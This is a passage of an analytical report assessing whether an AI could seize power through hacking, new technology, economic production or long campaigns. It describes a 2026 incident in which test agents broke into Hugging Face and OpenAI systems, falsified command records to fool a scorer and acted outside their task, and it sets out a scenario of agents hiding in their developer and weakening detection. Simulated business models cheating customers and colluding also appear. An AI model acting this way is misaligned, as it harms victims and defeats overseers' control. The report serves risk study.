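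Hacking gives much less control over territory, factories or armies. An intruder in a factory's computers can stop or damage the machines, but the factory makes nothing unless workers keep delivering materials and doing repairs. Any of those workers can cut the power. Soldiers who receive a strange order can call their commander to check it. An AI would need people or robots on site to keep control of what it had taken.

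### AI's hacking ability in late 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure important software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on tasks that involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

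AISI also built simulated company networks to test whether a model can carry out an entire attack. One of them requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten, and also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

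These networks were easier to attack than most real targets because they were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

However, AI models are getting better at hacking quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI can no longer measure by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, and the longest of these takes a human 12 hours.

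Attackers need to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting flaws. Epoch was less sure whether the model was also ahead at finding them. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use of the model, so organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

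People can soon download models that hack nearly as well as the best closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model itself, so anyone with enough hardware can run it privately and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model at hacking, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for two earlier models. The two groups used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily grown. If it stays about this size, an AI that became the world's best hacker would have roughly half a year before anyone could download an equally good one, and rival companies might catch up sooner.

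### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Hundreds of the agents instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

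OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not let anyone reach the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that others were using the same internal service for installing software, and they began leaving one another messages there. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95 per cent of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

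The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. The agents also got in each other's way. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent complains that another is blocking its work and has ignored requests to pause.

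The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags at the start, so the attack did not raise their scores.

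On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Early that morning a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, suddenly stopped running, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

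Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, then replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI was much slower to respond. Its agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what the activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems and had full control of a research cluster by the time the company began shutting the agents down on 19 July.

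This is stronger evidence of hacking ability than AISI's simulations because the agents found previously unknown flaws and broke into a real, defended company without being given access. AISI disclosed another case, in which agents in one of its own tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

The incident is weaker evidence about takeover. OpenAI supplied the computing power and had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. The agents learned to falsify the record of which commands they had run, and METR found such falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. But these were small trials, and whenever the agents explained why they wanted to tamper with records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. So the incident does not show how long they could have lasted while hiding from people trying to remove them.

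### Could hacking alone be enough?

An AI that could break into any computer connected to the internet would still lose access whenever defenders fixed flaws, changed passwords or rebuilt machines. It could try to break into networks faster than defenders removed it. If it had hidden access to 1,000 networks and defenders cleared a tenth of them each month, it would need only 100 new ones a month to replace those it lost. But the losses would probably come in bursts. Once investigators understood one intrusion, they could look for the same signs everywhere, and the AI might lose hundreds of networks in a week.

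Governments and companies can also disconnect their computers, though this is disruptive. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days after criminals attacked its business computers, and many petrol stations ran dry. A government would hesitate to disconnect its banks and hospitals, and an AI might exploit that. But a government that thought it was about to lose the whole country would accept far more damage than a company dealing with a criminal gang.

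Nuclear forces are harder to hack, because parts of their command systems do not depend on public networks. Each of Britain's nuclear submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, with orders for the commander in case an attack destroys the government. The letter is kept in a safe, where hackers cannot change it. Unless the AI also had some new technology for defeating these forces, its opponents could still retaliate.

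Keeping a system off the internet does not fully protect it from hacking. Around 2010 the Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 offline uranium centrifuges in Iran. False information might also be enough to start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI that deliberately caused such an alarm might set off a nuclear war, but the war would destroy much of the infrastructure the AI itself ran on. In Sotala's terms, the ability to cause one would be a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

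People who think hacking could achieve more point out that modern economies depend on software and that its owners are slow to fix it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights, even though it was an accident and the company immediately tried to fix it. Attackers can also study a security fix to find the flaw it corrects, then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and it turned eight of them into working attacks without human help.

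This reply is convincing about how much damage hacking could do, but much less convincing that hacking could give an AI control. An AI that kept crashing a country's computers would make the country poorer and easier to defeat, but the crashes alone would not defeat it.

An AI company may be a better target than a country. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario, agents hide inside the company that made them, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and recruit newer models as the company builds them. The company hands the agents more and more of its work, governments and armies come to rely on its products, and the agents eventually use that reliance to seize power. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step, establishing a lasting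 hidden presence inside the company, within about six months of the August report.

On this route, people would keep giving the AI computers and authority, so it would not have to capture factories or armies by hacking. It would need hacking only to stay hidden while this happened. It would also need to be patient, deceive people for a long time, and win over each new model. METR concluded in the spring that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. The July incident does not contradict this, but it suggests that an AI might have weeks or months before anyone investigated properly.

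### When defenders have similar AI

An AI's hacking power depends on how much better it is than the AI its opponents use. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has fixed it. The maker can search its own code for these flaws before release, and one fix protects every user who installs it.

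Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and its maker first uses a good AI to find and fix 90 per cent of them, leaving 20. An attacker with an equally good AI that tended to miss different flaws would expect to find 18 of the 20, and one might be enough. An attacker with the same AI could find almost none, because it would overlook the same flaws. An AI that had just moved well ahead of all others would therefore be most dangerous before defenders had used something similar to check their own software.

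Defenders also have to install the fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the organisation ordinarily keeps details of flaws private for several months after fixing them, partly to protect people who are slow to update. Keeping the details private may no longer be enough to protect them. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker therefore doesn't need the best AI to hack people who update slowly.

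Safeguards can also put defenders at a disadvantage. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2 instead. That model had refused none of the hacking tasks in a safety evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so it would also help an attacker.

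An AI company defending itself against its own models may also find that its best tool for investigating an attack is a model suspected of taking part. METR's team had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying about what it read, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

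## Could an AI win through new technology or economic production?

An AI that was far better at research than everyone else might build new technology that states could not counter, instead of persuading people or hacking existing machines. Bostrom thought superhuman technology research could produce new weapons and surveillance systems, and Yudkowsky's usual example is molecular machinery that copies itself.

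A large enough lead in technology can make up for weakness elsewhere. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. It did not need a brilliant commander to win. But the guns came from factories that had spent years developing them, and an AI would need either similar factories or a way to do without them.

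### Can thought replace experiment?

People who expect an AI to invent such weapons quickly usually assume it would need few experiments. Yudkowsky thinks scientists learn far less from their data than they could. In the 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In 2022 he pointed to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of Go by playing against itself for about a day.

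Both examples still require data. An AI might think of general relativity after watching an apple fall, but it could not tell from the apple whether Einstein or Newton was right, because their theories make almost identical predictions about it. Astronomers tested the two theories by photographing stars during a solar eclipse in 1919. AlphaZero could generate its own data because the rules of Go are short and completely known. Physicists also know the rules that govern molecules, but solving the equations exactly for a large molecule would take far more computing power than exists. Simulations therefore use approximations, which someone has to check in a laboratory.

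AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, where a model can test an idea and, if it fails, try another without waiting for a physical experiment. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and software checked every step of its proof. By 2026, AI was also making new mathematical discoveries.

Biology falls somewhere in between. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins well enough to save months of laboratory work, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. An AI inventing a new kind of machine would not have a comparable collection of experimental results to learn from.

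Robots can run experiments without technicians, though they still have to wait for the results. In 2023 A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, but its furnaces had to heat each sample for hours. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials. One of their reasons was that its software had analysed the X-ray measurements badly.

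Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compared intelligence to pilots in an air force, who are no use without planes. Research also needs data and experiments, and experiments can run only as fast as cells grow or machines move. Laws and institutions slow research down, and some things are physically impossible.

A simple formula shows how much these other needs could matter. If thinking takes up a share *t* of a project, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

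1 / [(1 − *t*) + *t*/*s*].

Suppose thinking takes six years of a ten-year weapons programme, and building and testing take four. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need the four years, so the programme would go only 2.5 times as fast.

Adding researchers also has limits. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

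An AI could also shorten the four years by choosing better experiments and running many at once. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly because he thinks it would gradually find ways around many obstacles. If only one side had a tenfold speed-up, it would be decades ahead after five years. The need for experiments may therefore delay a technological lead more than it limits the lead's eventual size.

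Critics of takeover scenarios add that an AI that has designed a new technology still has to build it. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production. Some of this delay is avoidable. The first P-51 Mustang flew in 1940, about six months after Britain ordered it, but its designers were using familiar technology, had an aircraft factory available, and did not have to hide their work.

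Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* sets aside advanced nanotechnology because it may run into physical limits. We know the laws of physics fairly well, and Nintil thinks it very unlikely that big regularities remain for an AI to exploit in unexpected ways. The essay still concludes that an AI could be dangerous with weapons a present-day engineer would recognise, if it thought fast, remembered everything and planned better than people. Much would depend on its surroundings, since the same AI could do very little in seventeenth-century London.

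### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

An AI with recognisable weapons would still face states that could retaliate by destroying cities. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things a country would have to do to disarm a nuclear rival in a surprise attack. It would have to stop the rival from launching as soon as it detected the attack, then destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos, and shoot down any missiles that survived. The attacking country's leaders would also have to overcome their own reluctance to use nuclear weapons, which an AI might not share.

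Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to missile defense has been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would spend a tenth as much as the attacker. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating intellectual work, even without progress in robotics.

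A tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If both became free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require large cuts in the remaining costs, which include materials and physical work. Some components could become cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

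Submarines are probably the hardest targets. Pimpale proposes searching for them with radar and laser satellites and following them with underwater drones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks this would be extremely difficult. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

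The attacker would have to find every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each. The attacker's chance of destroying all ten is about 60 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance overall, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each submarine. It also could not rehearse the attack.

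Rapid technological progress would make defense much harder. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast, that decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because weapons improved slowly enough for rivals to respond. If the United States had acquired a modern long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

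These arguments are about one state attacking another. An AI acting alone would have a harder task, because it would have to disarm every nuclear power. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that a state able to do this to all its rivals at once, without suffering unacceptable damage, would have a decisive strategic advantage. An AI would also need launch sites, shipyards and large numbers of satellites. Other countries would notice these and might enlarge their arsenals or attack the data centres and chip factories behind the project before it was finished.

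An AI would probably do better to work through a government that already had such programmes. The AI might also escape retaliation if nobody could trace the attack, but it would still have to survive the damage.

### Can AI run a profitable business?

Economic production would be a more open route. An AI would sell things people wanted, spend the proceeds on computers and factories, and keep growing until it could outproduce everyone else. A company with a billion dollars in annual sales would need to double them about 17 times to exceed the world's current output. At one doubling a year, which is far faster than large companies normally grow, that would take about 17 years.

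AI-run businesses have mostly struggled to grow. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The AI found suppliers for unusual goods, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the AI as a shopkeeper. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in a second phase, newer models with better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. People still stocked the shelves and stepped in when the AI made mistakes. An employee stopped it from signing an illegal contract for onion futures by telling it about the law.

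In simulations, models do better but still fall well short of people. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test where a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Andon Labs, which designed the test and helped run Anthropic's shop, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, and that it promised a customer a refund but didn't pay it. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A real business that cheated customers and fixed prices might face lawsuits.

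Andon Labs has also put AI in charge of real premises, with human staff. A café in Stockholm took in $5,700 in its first weeks but spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The AI ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, apparently because it forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of the text it could process at one time. A San Francisco shop had used up $40,000 of its $100,000 after about five months (Slashdot, 2026, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*).

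In other tests, models chose their own businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and a computer for 72 hours. None earned anything, and together they lost nearly $3,200, mostly on the cost of running the models. One sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done.

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 real businesses run by three of the strongest public models. Each business started with $1,000 and could not send unsolicited sales messages, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

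| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, so this is weak evidence about what the models could do in a year. An AI trying to get rich could also choose work that suited it better than running a café, such as programming or financial trading. The longer tests are more informative. The models' main weaknesses in them were forgetting earlier decisions and giving in to customers, and developers might fix both without making the models much more intelligent.

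### When does wealth become power?

Even a very profitable AI would depend on people to respect its property. The law does not generally let an AI own anything, so a person or company would be the legal owner of its money. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* describes a service that lets AI agents open business accounts and send payments on behalf of users. By default, the agents cannot move money on their own authority.

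Human owners can lose their property too. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who controlled the oil company Yukos. A state-owned company ended up with most of Yukos's assets. Khodorkovsky could afford excellent lawyers, but the government could influence the courts. An AI whose owner was under arrest might not even have a right to appear in court.

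An AI's wealth would be much safer if spent on things that worked without anyone's permission, such as factories run by machines that only the AI controlled. Governments might also hesitate to seize a company that made most of their chips or maintained their weapons. The AI would be in more danger earlier, when it was rich enough to alarm people but still needed banks, suppliers and courts. A cautious AI might stay small or spread its property among many human owners, although any of them could then betray it.

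### How soon could AI do without people?

An AI that killed or drove away the people who maintain its hardware would soon stop running. Data centres usually have backup fuel for a few days at most. Their chips also fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced most to hardware. Software can move work off a broken machine, but someone eventually has to replace the machine.

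Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, sets a demanding standard for independence. A self-sufficient population of AIs could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, doing this with today's technology would require robots to repair power stations and buildings, mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres to hold them. The AIs would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out, and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

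Cotra thinks AI might reach this point within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the chance of it happening within 20 years is less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

Their main disagreement is about robots. Cotra says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not very useful yet, and she suspects their software limits them more than their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is too expensive to use. He also points to Starship's delivery robots, which seemed about to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't.

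Even good robots would take time to build. If companies made 10,000 this year and doubled production annually, they would make about 10 million ten years from now, and would have made about 20 million in total by then. Kokotajlo expects a much faster change once AI is superintelligent. He told Luisa Rodriguez that converting car factories to make robots could create a robot economy in months.

An AI may find practical knowledge as hard to get as robots. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will have strong reasons to train AI on those jobs, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply depends on the AI having time to make mistakes while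 its existing chips still work.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, but nobody has mapped the whole supply chain to check. Cotra would like researchers to track the number as it falls, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, since a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile to do whatever its machines can't.

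## Can an AI avoid fatal errors over a long campaign?

An AI that needed robots, factories or a network of human supporters would probably need years to acquire them. It would have to take thousands of actions in that time, and some mistakes could get it shut down. So an AI might be good at every part of a takeover and still be very unlikely to complete one.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, the AI succeeds at each with probability *p*, and the result of one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing two steps is *p* × *p*, and the chance of completing all of them is

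*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

An AI that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 in a row without an error. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has about the same chance of completing 1,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000, it would need to average no more than about one error in every 9,500 steps.

By the same arithmetic, a slight gain in accuracy on single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model that is 99 per cent accurate on each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. A model that is 99.9 per cent accurate has the same chance of completing about 693, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

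Nobody knows how many steps a takeover would take, or what should count as one step. The philosopher Toby Ord avoided this problem by measuring tasks in human working time, as METR does for its time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If *T* is its 50 per cent time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

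2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

By November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about one working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives this figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, citing a report in The Information about METR's latest measurements. If 40 hours is the 50 per cent horizon, Ord's model implies much shorter horizons at higher success rates:

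| Success rate | Longest task, as a share of *T* | Longest task if *T* is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | About 1/3 | 13 hours |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 3.5 minutes |

A campaign that would take one skilled person two working years, or about 4,000 hours, is 100 half-lives long for this agent, so the agent's chance of success would be about one in a million trillion trillion. A takeover would presumably involve far more than two years of human work.

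These odds could improve quickly. Faisal also reports that the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 50 per cent horizon would reach two working years around the end of 2028. Under Ord's model, the 99 per cent horizon would reach the same length almost two years later. Ord estimated the gap between the two horizons at about four years when the doubling time was seven months.

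### Does the half-life model fit the data?

Ord tested the model on METR's results from 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The model fit the results about as well overall as the curve METR had used, despite having one adjustable number instead of two.

The 80 per cent horizons don't match the model's predictions well, however. The model predicts them to be about a third as long as the 50 per cent horizons, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long. METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50 per cent horizon as about 12 hours, and its 80 per cent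 horizon was a little over an hour.

So agents fail more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and succeed more often on long ones. METR's curve allows for this by adding a second number, *β*, which sets how steeply success falls:

1 / [1 + (*t*/*T*)<sup>*β*</sup>].

GPT-5's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8. Its 99 per cent horizon would then be about 1/280 of its 50 per cent horizon, or half a minute. But its chance of completing a task 100 times as long as its 50 per cent horizon would be about 2 per cent, instead of practically zero. Both figures are extrapolations, and Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95 per cent horizon with confidence. The two curves look similar over the range METR tested but give very different success rates for much longer tasks, such as a takeover.

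One explanation for the flatter curve is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord adopted this view in 2026, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If this view is right, an AI that survived the start of a long campaign would be less likely to fail from then on.

Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5 per cent chance in each hour of an easy one, and a test contains equal numbers of both. It completes 72.5 per cent of the one-hour tasks. If it had the same constant failure rate on every task, it would complete only 4 per cent of the ten-hour tasks. It actually completes 30 per cent, because it still completes about 60 per cent of the easy ones.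 Its failure rate therefore seems to fall with time, even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as easy as the same work on its own. In each of four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists that the models had to read. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that a long campaign could make even its early steps harder.

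Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the doubling time.

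METR's estimates had also become very uncertain because the best models could do nearly all of its tasks. Cotra, who works there, gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, which let METR measure horizons of about a week.

AI agents still do worse on real work inside AI companies than on these tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend suggests. A planner estimating its chances in a real campaign should therefore give more weight to the internal figures than to the week-long horizon.

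### Catching errors

Ord's original model leaves little room for recovery, since any failed subtask ruins the whole task, but people often notice and fix their mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed fewer than 1 per cent of tasks eight times as long, at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 per cent. They may have been better than the agents at fixing mistakes, or the average may have combined strong and weak performers.

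Error correction can make a very large difference. If an AI makes an error on a share *e* of its steps, and catches and repairs a share *c* of those errors in time, the failure rate per step is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

An AI that errs on 1 per cent of steps and fixes none of its errors has about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 steps. If it catches and fixes 99 per cent of its errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance rises to 90 per cent. If it catches and fixes only 90 per cent, its chance is 37 per cent. An AI could therefore gain more from better checking than from making slightly fewer mistakes.

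*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers split the puzzle into single moves, asked language models for each move several times, and took the answer that won a vote. The system completed all the moves without an error.

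Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, at least two of three answers will be wrong only about once in 3,400 votes. Collecting more answers when the vote is close reduces the risk further. A few of the Hanoi moves took many more rounds than the rest, but the models' errors varied enough for the right move to win.

Splitting a task can also stop errors from causing more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, so any failure would be in execution. The models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. Clearing the record before each step should help too, provided the AI can tell which parts to keep, since forgetting what it had told an official the month before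 could be dangerous.

A takeover would be much harder to split into checkable steps than the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle's rules never change, nobody interferes with the disks, and each step leads to a known position. An AI could check some programming in a similar way by running a test after every change, but it would have no comparable test for whether a minister believed its excuse.

AI errors are also usually not independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when METR ran an agent on the same task several times, all the runs had the same result in 83 per cent of cases. Independent runs would have had the same result in about 60 per cent. An agent that fails a task is therefore likely to fail it again, and a copy of that agent is likely to fail it too.

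*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 very easy questions, found a similar pattern. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. Those five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent.

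If every try were independent, 97 per cent accuracy would give only a 61 per cent chance of 16 correct answers in a row. The models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its tries. Voting among a model's tries can't fix those errors, because every try is wrong. Using a different company's model might not help either, since in one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question.

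The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People got only 91 per cent of the original questions right on a single try, without calculators or other tools. Misreading images caused 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, a weakness that would matter more to an AI running a factory than to one breaking into computers. More reasoning raised one model's consistency (Gemini 4 Carbon) from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision.

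### Mistakes an AI cannot undo

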